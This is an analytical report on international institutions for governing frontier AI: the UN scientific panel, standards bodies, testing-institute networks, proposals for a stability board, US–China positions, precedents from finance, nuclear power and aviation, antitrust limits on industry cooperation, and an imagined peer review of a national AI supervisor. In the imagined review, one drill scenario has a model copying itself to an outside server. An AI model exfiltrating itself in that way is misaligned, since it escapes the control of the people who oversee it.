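The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must report every year on the evidence without telling governments what to do. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

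The panel presented its first assessment in Geneva in July, at a new UN forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which 170 countries attended. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety discussions there with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. In their commentary, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that the scientists and diplomats have no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal link before the next Dialogue in May 2027. The IPCC's approval sessions, though tedious, provide this kind of link. The commentary also calls for a trust fund like the IPCC's, to pay for people from poorer countries to attend.

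A harder problem for both groups is that they rely mostly on published evidence, while companies do most of the research on advanced AI in private. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents, much as the WHO's software collects reports of disease. The monitor can find accidents that journalists have reported, but not test results that companies have kept private.

### Standards: good management and comparable tests

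The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards for industry, set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. An international standard normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

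The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023. An organisation that follows it has to make somebody responsible for its AI systems, assess their risks, keep records and correct what goes wrong. It can hire an outside auditor to certify that it does all this. But the standard sets no limits on what a model can do or how much risk is acceptable, so a company could follow every step, decide that a serious risk was acceptable and keep its certificate. ISO/IEC standards are also voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them.

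In November 2024, government institutes and equivalent offices that test AI models directly formed a network in San Francisco. They represented Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China was not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as part of a move away from the word "safety".

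The network has run several joint tests. In the first, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, on its general knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent facts. In the second, they checked whether two models' safeguards worked as well in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, as in English. In the third, they examined whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, would leak private information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

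The main purpose was to learn how to test models in the same way. Two institutes can get different results from the same model because they word a question differently, allow different numbers of attempts or use another AI model to mark the answers. The Basel Committee had a similar aim when it gave 32 banks the same hypothetical loans to assess, but the AI exercise examined the testers as much as the model. Until the institutes know how much of the difference in results comes from their methods, a government cannot safely rely on another country's result.

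The network has not set a pass mark for models, and it cannot delay a release. Some of its members test models before release. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with the companies' consent.

### Review: companies describe themselves

In 2023 the G7 started the Hiroshima Process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In February 2025 the OECD introduced a reporting framework so that outsiders could see what these organisations were doing to follow the code.

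Participating companies answer a long questionnaire on subjects including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reported in the first round. Readers can compare their answers because the questions were the same. But the OECD does not visit the companies, test their claims or grade them. Most peer reviews begin with a similar self-assessment, but a review normally follows.

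States do not review each other's AI regulation as they review controls on money laundering through the FATF. The OECD has published studies of AI policy in individual countries, including Germany and Egypt, at their governments' request. These studies cover topics ranging from research funding to skills and do not measure a regulator against an agreed safety standard. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires each party to report, within two years of joining, on how it is carrying out its obligations. These reports resemble those that countries write under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the treaty deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

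Governments sometimes examine each other's companies. In September 2025 the American institute published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and strongly criticized their security. It could run the tests without China's cooperation because anyone could download the models. Other governments can learn something about a product from this kind of test, but nothing about how well China regulates its companies.

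Peer review of AI regulators would be hard to start now, even if governments wanted it, because reviewers need an agreed standard and many countries have no AI regulator to review.

### Four designs from 2021 to 2023

Canada's proposal closely resembles the Digital Stability Board, which Robert Fay and Rohinton Medhora of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed in 2021. Fay worked at the Bank of Canada when Mark Carney, now prime minister, was its governor. The board would have covered digital technology in general, including AI, social media platforms and the use of personal data. Officials from member countries would have run it, and civil society and other outsiders would have had a larger role than they have in the FSB.

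The Digital Stability Board's tasks came almost directly from the FSB. It would have looked for vulnerabilities, coordinated the bodies that write standards, advised on good practice and monitored how countries responded. Like the FSB, it would have depended on members to turn its advice into law. Fay and Medhora did not propose that it test products.

In 2023 the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed an advisory body on AI. Its interim report that December, *Governing AI for Humanity*, put off the choice of an institution and listed seven functions instead. In simplified form, they were:

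1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it could do.
2. Make different countries' ways of governing AI work together.
3. Develop and harmonise standards for safety and risk management.
4. Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Share talent, computing power, data and models.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Hold states to binding norms and check that they comply.

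The list runs roughly from the functions that are easiest for governments to accept to those that are hardest. The IPCC was the obvious precedent for the first. The advisers borrowed the sixth from central banking, where officials watch for weaknesses that could spread through the whole financial system, as well as checking whether each bank is sound. Membership would be open to all states, as it is at the UN.

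In their final report in September 2024, the advisers recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and both now exist. They did not recommend an agency with enforcement powers, but left the possibility open. UN members have therefore set up much of what the first function calls for and almost nothing for the seventh.

Ho and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on institutions for advanced AI, divided the work between four possible bodies:

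| Body | Main task | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities | IPCC |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance | ICAO, IAEA, FATF |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, a vaccine partnership |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers and computing power together to work on safety | CERN, ITER |

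CERN and ITER are large international research projects in particle physics and nuclear fusion. Only the second of the four bodies would need much authority over governments. Separating the tasks also means a dispute about inspections need not stop the scientists from publishing. But governments could fund the popular bodies and keep postponing the one that checks compliance.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for enforcement. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. It would agree minimum standards with its members and examine whether each national regulator was applying them. The system would not cover military AI. Its precedents are ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping.

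Member countries would impose the penalties, not the organisation. If it certified countries A and B but not C, A and B would stop importing goods and services made with C's AI systems, and would stop selling C the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. C's companies would then have a reason to ask their own government for a proper regulator. Similarly, when a country supervises its airlines badly, the FAA stops them from opening new routes to the United States.

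The import ban would be much harder to apply than the FAA's rule, because a customs officer cannot tell which AI system helped to design a pump, while an aircraft has its registration painted on its side. Controls on chips are more practical, since few companies make the most advanced ones. Even so, certification would work only if countries with large markets or chip factories took part.

### The AI companies' call for an American-led group

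The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI joined leaders for a private lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the executives called for the United States to lead a coalition, without China, on AI rules and standards. Much of this comes from an unnamed source who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC.

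According to that source, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted members to cooperate on controlled access to frontier models, on trade in chips and other critical components, and on countering the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. OpenAI itself released some of Sam Altman's remarks, which sound rather different. He asked for a forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", analyses capabilities and risks impartially, and gives countries a place to cooperate. Standards seem unlikely to be globally accepted if China has no part in writing them.

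As far as the reports show, the executives did not name a precedent. PYMNTS compared the idea to "a kind of NATO for AI", which fits Amodei's reported version better than Altman's. The coalition would get its power from its members' control over models and chips, so it could act without a treaty that every country accepted. Outsiders would have less reason to regard its rules as fair, particularly because the companies subject to those rules had helped suggest them.

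The timing was awkward because, a few days earlier, the US government had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Allies could see that American leadership might include the power to switch off models their economies relied on. Carney reportedly agreed at the lunch that the United States could lead on standards, but he had already drawn a different lesson from the cutoff.

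### The Finland–Norway call and the UN

The September call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for an international institution also contained demands that companies and governments could meet sooner. The President of the Republic of Finland published the text, which makes three requests:

- Companies should publish safety protocols, test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
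- Governments should coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to each other and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should build on existing bodies as they explore the new institution for standards, verification and meetings about newly capable models.

The testing in the first request is "mandatory", so governments would need to pass laws. The third request is more cautious, because states would only explore the idea of an institution. The signatories did not choose a precedent or say which capabilities should trigger a meeting, who would measure them or what a meeting could decide. Combining standards with verification resembles the IAEA's approach, while the meetings are closer to those of the WHO's emergency committee.

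The original signatories came from every inhabited continent except South America and included the leaders of Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among them. By 13 October, more than 30 countries had signed, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

Komaitis supports the call for testing but would not put a new institution at the centre. His model is the internet, where separate organisations manage technical standards, addresses and domain names, and none runs the whole network. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, governments, companies and universities built their own response teams. In 1990 they set up a forum, FIRST, where the teams could share what they learned.

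Komaitis proposes that countries build their own AI testing institutes and link them. A test in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi, and the other institutes should quickly learn of any flaw that one finds. Accreditation would show which institutes could be trusted with access to frontier models. This system could grow out of the existing network, and a hostile government would have no single body to block. The institutes would produce evidence but could not order anyone to act on it.

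Some of the September requests have since become promises. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies backed a declaration in Paris, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Two weeks later the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Finland's minister there, Lulu Ranne, said that the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Her ministry described the main message in much vaguer terms than the call, as the need for well-governed, human-centred AI with more evenly shared benefits.

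In November, Guterres called for an international framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so most of that work will fall to his successor. A framework could be anything from a set of principles to a treaty, but a year is a short time to negotiate a treaty. WHO members took more than three years to agree on the Pandemic Agreement, and they are still negotiating its annex.

### Canada's technology stability board

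Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. He was governor of the Bank of Canada during the 2008 crisis and later of the Bank of England. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports his reaction when Anthropic had to cut off its foreign users in June. He said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn from it. Before 2008, banks were so closely linked that one failure could bring down others, and he saw "similar things in terms of model risk". He proposed a wider choice of models, so that losing one would do less damage.

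In mid-September Carney said that a global "technology stability" body similar to the FSB would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. Solomon said the body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

The FSB does not test new kinds of bonds or funds before banks can sell them, and it does not license banks. A board that examined each new AI model would be more like the FAA, which certifies aircraft designs. Carney's concern in June that too many users depended on too few models is much closer to the FSB's normal work.

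Solomon's description could fit two different bodies. One would test the most advanced models in its own laboratory, which would require capable staff and companies willing or obliged to hand over their models. The other would agree on the tests and leave national institutes to run them, which is closer to how the FSB works with national supervisors. The second would be cheaper and quicker to set up because the institutes already exist. In either case, someone would have to decide what happens when a model fails. If the board had the same powers as the FSB, it could only recommend a delay, and a government would have to impose it.

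The public accounts of the proposal do not settle these points or specify who the members would be, though Solomon began with the G7 and the G20. The choice matters because China belongs to the G20 but not the G7.

Canada was also modest about its role at first. When reporters asked Solomon on 23 September whether Canada was taking a leading role on the board, he pointed to planned domestic rules for chatbots and $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

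In November, Carney pressed harder at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, warning of risks to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he proposed methods for monitoring AI and a way to share the lessons of incidents. Both are ordinary tasks for a body like the FSB and require no access to unreleased models. When Solomon called the matter urgent in December, as Karadeglija reported, Canada was still trying to persuade other governments to join a board.

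### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, have taken different public positions. Donald Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation in November, while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Trump's officials had said much the same at the UN a year earlier, when they rejected any attempt by international bodies to centralize control of AI. But the United States still takes part in some joint work. American experts help write ISO/IEC standards, and the American institute was a founding member of the testing network. The government seems willing to cooperate on technical methods as long as no foreign body can tell an American company what to do. Its export controls in June showed that it is willing to restrict models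 when it makes the decision alone.

China prefers to work through the UN, where it has many allies among developing countries. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits and coordinate rules, especially for poorer countries. The Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reported that Xi urged governments in Shenzhen to keep trade and technology development open. His remarks were presumably aimed in part at American limits on advanced chip sales to China.

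Two days earlier, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, had announced "an important consensus" on AI among the Asia-Pacific economies, which include the United States (AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026)). That consensus evidently did not extend to global regulation.

China's support for cooperation has not yet committed it to much either. Xi met Carney on 17 November, and they agreed to work together more closely, according to the Canadian account of their talks. EconoTimes points out that the account mentions no mechanism or timetable. Joining a board that tested models before release would require far more of China, because its own companies would have to submit their models too.

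## How the cases compare and whether they carry over to AI

Canada's board, the Finnish–Norwegian institution and most other proposals for AI borrow from bodies with very different powers and records. Here are the eight cases side by side:

| Case | Legal basis | Who is reviewed | Are results public? | After a bad result | Event that created or strengthened it | Best-documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
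| FSB and IMF | Soft law (FSB), treaty (IMF) | State: ministries, central banks, supervisors | Mostly, but not the early warnings | Progress report | Financial crisis of 2008 | Few clear warnings from the IMF before 2008 |
| Basel Committee | Soft law | State: its bank rules | Yes, with grades | No penalty | Herstatt's collapse, 1974; crisis of 2008 | Many banks short of good-quality capital in 2007–09 |
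| FATF | Soft law | State: laws and results | Yes, with ratings | Closer checks, then grey or black list | Drug trade of the 1980s; attacks of September 2001 | Widespread gap between laws and results |
| IAEA and Convention on Nuclear Safety | Treaty, with soft-law standards | Regulator, by invitation; state, through its own report | Partly | No penalty | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 | Little action in Japan after the 2007 mission |
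| WENRA and EU reviews | Voluntary; partly EU law since 2014 | Regulator's rules and companies' plants | Yes | National action plan | EU enlargement; Fukushima, 2011 | Protections agreed after earlier accidents still missing in 2012 |
| INPO and WANO | Private membership | Company | No | Pressure from other operators; at INPO, dearer insurance | Three Mile Island, 1979; Chernobyl, 1986 | Years of corrosion at Davis-Besse, found in 2002 |
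| ICAO | Treaty with opt-outs | Regulator | Yes, with scores | Other governments may restrict flights | Postwar air travel; rising accidents in the 1990s | Reliance abroad on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX |
| WHO | Treaty, with voluntary evaluations | State | Yes, with scores | No penalty | SARS, 2003; Ebola, 2014–16 | Little action by most governments after the alarm of January 2020 |

Reviews put pressure on a government when outsiders can refuse the country something it wants, such as a bank loan or a landing slot. This pressure does not depend on a treaty. The FATF works without one and influences governments more than the Convention on Nuclear Safety does. Monaco and Thailand gave way to such pressure, but the United States, the EU and Russia mostly did not. This is a problem for a global AI body because the two countries with the most advanced AI developers are also among the hardest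 to shut out.

Several of the failures were outside the scope of the reviews. The IMF's check for vulnerable countries left out rich countries, Japan's 2007 review did not cover tsunamis, and ICAO's auditors do not read aircraft software. Whoever sets a review's scope therefore has a large influence on its result.

In other cases people knew about the problem and did too little. European regulators had known since the 1980s which protections their nuclear plants lacked, and the WHO raised the alarm while most countries still had few cases or none. Laws have also generally changed faster than practice. WENRA's members are the main exception, since their plants often met standards that their rules did not yet require.

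### Three views of the precedents

Microsoft is among those who would build on existing models. It envisions three layers, with industry standards supporting national regulation and international agreements covering cross-border issues. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a mostly Chinese group of experts, also draws on other sectors but calls for the UN to be at the centre. It criticises export controls and "technological blockades", which suggests that its contributors' views are far from those of the American executives who proposed a coalition without China.

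Critics have focused on the idea of "an IAEA for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history and collected the usual objections. Inspectors can find and measure uranium more easily than software. AI changes faster than an agency can respond, and companies lead its development, whereas governments built the first reactors and bombs. No shared view of the danger has formed like the one that followed Hiroshima, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, also thinks verification is technically almost impossible, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

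Most of these objections apply to the IAEA's safeguards inspections, which are powerful but hard to copy. They apply much less to its safety missions, which are easier to copy but have little power because governments can more easily ignore them. Supporters of an IAEA for AI need to say which of these activities they have in mind.

Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that a precedent can be useful even when it would not work for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. China could easily see a US-led AI coalition the same way.

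Komaitis is sceptical of any central institution and prefers a network of national institutes. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) similarly propose strengthening the weak and overlapping institutions that already deal with AI, which is more realistic than waiting for a new treaty. But the internet is an imperfect precedent, as Komaitis partly concedes when he calls AI far more concentrated. After the Morris worm, a university could repair its own computers, whereas an institute in Nairobi can study an unreleased frontier model only if the company, or a government with power over the company, gives it access.

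### Standards that take years

ICAO and the Basel Committee take years to agree on a standard, and their members may take years more to apply it. AI companies release new models every few months, so a standard that requires particular tests could be out of date before any country writes it into law.

Standards last longer if they set an aim and leave the method open, as many of WENRA's do. An AI standard could require that a supervisor see the results of tests for dangerous abilities before a model is released, without specifying which tests. Any numbers could go in an annex that members revise often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one proposal for states to meet at least once a year to adjust a threshold, and another for changes every couple of months.

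International bodies can also move quickly when their members want them to, as European regulators did with the stress tests after Fukushima. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, conclude from five security agreements that bodies in fast-moving fields need their own strong technical staff to notice when the rules are out of date.

The drawback of general aims is that they give governments more room to argue that they have complied. Even so, the speed at which AI models change is a better argument against detailed standards for models than against peer review. A supervisor's legal powers and staff change much more slowly than the models it supervises, so a peer review of them could stay useful for several years.

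### Countries with no AI supervisor

Most countries have no authority that supervises frontier developers, and those that have begun supervising them are short of money and people. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, point out that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, less than major private laboratories spend in a week. Regulators generally cannot match the companies' staff or computing power, and rely on what developers report or agree to show them. The EU has gone further than most. Its AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them.

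But few countries have a frontier developer to supervise, just as few certify large airliners. The others mainly need people who can judge how AI performs in their own country and question a foreign supervisor's conclusions. Komaitis gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who notices a problem with a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Small countries could also share experts, as several Caribbean states share aviation inspectors.

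Reviewers can also report that a country has no supervisor. The FSB similarly listed countries with no rules for crypto-assets. In Thailand, a damning audit led the government to replace its aviation department. So although the shortage of AI supervisors makes a worldwide review programme premature, a few countries could still begin.

### Evidence inside a few companies

The companies that train frontier models, most of them American or Chinese, know how the models were trained, what their own tests found and what has gone wrong since. Komaitis warns that governments may come to depend on these companies for the evidence needed to regulate them.

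Companies in other industries have also known more than their regulators. Boeing knew more about its new software than the FAA did, and TEPCO had a higher estimate of the tsunami risk than the official one. But bank supervisors and nuclear regulators normally have the legal power to demand documents and enter company premises, while many government AI testers still have to ask for access. An international body cannot give national authorities that power, but it could state in its standard that every supervisor needs it.

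The concentration of AI companies in two countries could make the work easier, because a global body would need to examine very few supervisors. But if either country refused to take part, the body could not get a large share of the evidence. Aviation is a partial comparison, because Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners and other countries rely heavily on the regulators in the United States and Europe. Those regulators have a reason to satisfy other countries, because an airliner is hard to sell without a certificate that other countries accept. But AI companies can sell to most of the world without one.

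### No capital ratio for AI

Governments have not agreed on a measure of AI risk comparable to a bank's capital ratio. The most popular substitute is the amount of computing a developer uses to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and outsiders can track computing because the specialised chips come from a few suppliers.

There is little agreement on where to set the threshold for training compute. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, it ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The EU uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and a since-revoked order by President Biden used 10²⁶.

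Any fixed threshold also becomes a worse measure of a model's capability as training methods improve. Suppose a model takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts it above the EU's threshold. If a better method halves the number of operations needed, an equally capable model takes 0.75 × 10²⁵ and falls below the threshold. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the computing used to improve or run a model after its main training.

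Testing what a model can do is more direct, but Scholefield and colleagues described it in 2025 as an immature science. Britain's AI institute had said its tests could not certify a model as safe. The results can also be hard to interpret. A model that cannot answer difficult questions about viruses will probably not help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still not help an amateur much. One researcher suggests starting from evidence that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts get further with the model's help.

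But capital ratios are less precise than they look, because they depend partly on each bank's methods, and nuclear reviewers manage without any single number. Another approach, which Scholefield and colleagues trace to other high-risk industries, is to require the developer to produce positive evidence that its model is safe. Foreign reviewers could then examine how carefully the supervisor had checked that evidence. The lack of an agreed measure is a serious obstacle to a rule that automatically blocks a release, but less of an obstacle to judging whether a supervisor is competent.

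### Rivals and military secrets

Governments may hide what their best models can do because they expect to use those models against each other. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They also think the United States sees no reason to bind its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home.

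The 1972 convention banning biological weapons shows how badly a treaty can fail under such conditions. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method, partly to protect companies' confidential information. The same worries about security and trade secrets would arise with AI.

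Some proposals avoid part of the problem by covering only civilian AI, just as the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil power plants. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI because a bank and an army may use the same general-purpose model, while a power station and a warhead are different objects.

Rivals do sometimes agree to inspections. Under the START treaties, American and Russian officials inspected each other's nuclear forces for years, until Russia halted the visits in 2022. Hatz cites research suggesting that checks on AI chips might make verification about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

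Rivalry between the United States and China is the strongest of the seven objections if the new body is to test American and Chinese models itself. Reviewers who examined only the supervisors would need much less secret material, because they can ask who has the authority to delay a release without seeing any model weights. Either government might still refuse to admit them.

### Building before the disaster

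The bodies in all eight cases gained new powers or new work after an accident, a crisis or an attack, or as dangers grew. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. They think a crisis in AI may finally make cooperation possible by weakening the governments and companies that would otherwise block it.

This is a fair reading of the record, but useful work may still be possible before a disaster. No single great disaster led to the creation of the FATF, WENRA or ICAO. The same Chatham House paper observes that crises more often bring existing mechanisms into use than create new ones. The FSB and the European stress tests, for example, built on earlier cooperation.

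A disaster may not be enough either. Hatz describes the years after Hiroshima as a rare period when powerful people took radical plans for international control seriously. The Cold War ended it within a few years. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements now, decide what would trigger them and give AI institutes formal duties in an emergency. Officials might prepare for one kind of accident and face another, but preparing still seems better than writing the rules in the week after an accident, when the companies involved would know far more than anybody else.

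### When competitors cooperate

AI companies could review each other, as nuclear operators do through INPO, but they compete for the same customers, which exposes them to competition law. Most American utilities did not compete this way in 1979, so they had little to fear from it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later four subscribers sued all four companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would give customers less for their money.

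The plaintiffs complain that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They accept that one company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. A lawsuit does not prove that the companies broke the law, but the prospect of being sued may be enough to make a company's lawyers cautious.

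Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work could begin without one. Three days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the work had begun. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had already tried to put an antitrust exemption into a defence bill.

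The idea has met suspicion. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao call the request a "ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

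The experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too, but thought that guidance from the authorities would help. American courts judge many agreements between competitors by their actual effects on competition, under a test called the "rule of reason". Some experts thought this test could already separate real safety work from a disguised cartel. Another doubted that safety benefits could legally offset harm to competition, citing a case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

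Several sources recommend asking the antitrust authorities for an opinion on a specific plan before carrying it out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the FTC are updating their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which date from 2000. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

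The legal risk therefore depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for testing models, or a warning about a security flaw, looks much like what INPO's members do. An agreement on when to release a product carries far more legal risk, even if the motive is good. Companies could also commit to outside checks instead of checking each other. Several promised independent external audits in a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, though Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that nobody can enforce the promise.

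Competition law is a minor obstacle to a body run by governments. If supervisors review each other and each decides separately what the companies it oversees must do, the companies have made no agreement with each other.

### An imaginary review of an AI supervisor

Suppose a country called Arden has two companies that train frontier models and an AI Authority that supervises them. Arden agrees to let other countries review the Authority.

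The reviewers would first need a standard that describes a competent supervisor. It might require the legal power to see a company's test results, enough technical staff to question them, a duty on companies to report serious incidents, and the authority to delay a release. No such international standard exists. The G7's code of conduct and ISO/IEC 42001 are written for companies and other organisations, and the EU's AI Act applies only in the EU market. But drafters could fairly easily adapt ICAO's eight elements of a good aviation regulator.

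The first evidence would be the Authority's assessment of itself. The team would then choose three recent releases and ask for the complete file on each, including what the company disclosed, what the Authority tested, and how the Authority acted on the results. It would interview staff at the Authority and both companies. It could also run a drill, such as telling officials late on a Friday that a model had copied itself to an outside server and seeing whom they called.

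In this example, Arden's law is excellent. The Authority had four weeks to test one model and tested it well, but it had three days for the next. The third company file shows that the developer retrained its model after the tests and that nobody repeated them. Arden would do well on technical compliance but badly on effectiveness, and a questionnaire would probably have missed the difference.

National testing institutes already have some of this evidence in their records, but they may have promised the companies to keep the details private. Arden would need a law, or a clause in its agreements with the companies, to let visiting reviewers read the files under strict confidentiality. The reviewers would not need a copy of the model.

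Reviewers are the easiest part to supply. Members of the international testing network could lend experts, and a team of five or six would be enough. A Chinese reviewer, or a review of China, would need a separate arrangement. The team should also exclude anyone who recently worked for either of Arden's companies or their competitors, which may be difficult because governments and developers recruit from the same small group of people.

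Governments have not agreed on what should happen after a bad review. A first step could be a published report with a deadline for fixing the problems. Arden, for example, could have a year to show that it now repeats tests when a model changes. If it did nothing, other governments could stop accepting the Authority's clearance and insist on their own tests before hospitals, banks or ministries used Arden's models. Arden's companies would lose time and sales, which would give them a reason to want a better supervisor. Aviation regulators already respond to each other's failings in roughly this way.

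That penalty would work only if the other governments could do without Arden's models for a while. They probably could if Arden were a small country with one strong competitor abroad. But if its two companies made the best models in the world, many ministries and banks in other countries would already depend on them, and those governments might accept the Authority's word.
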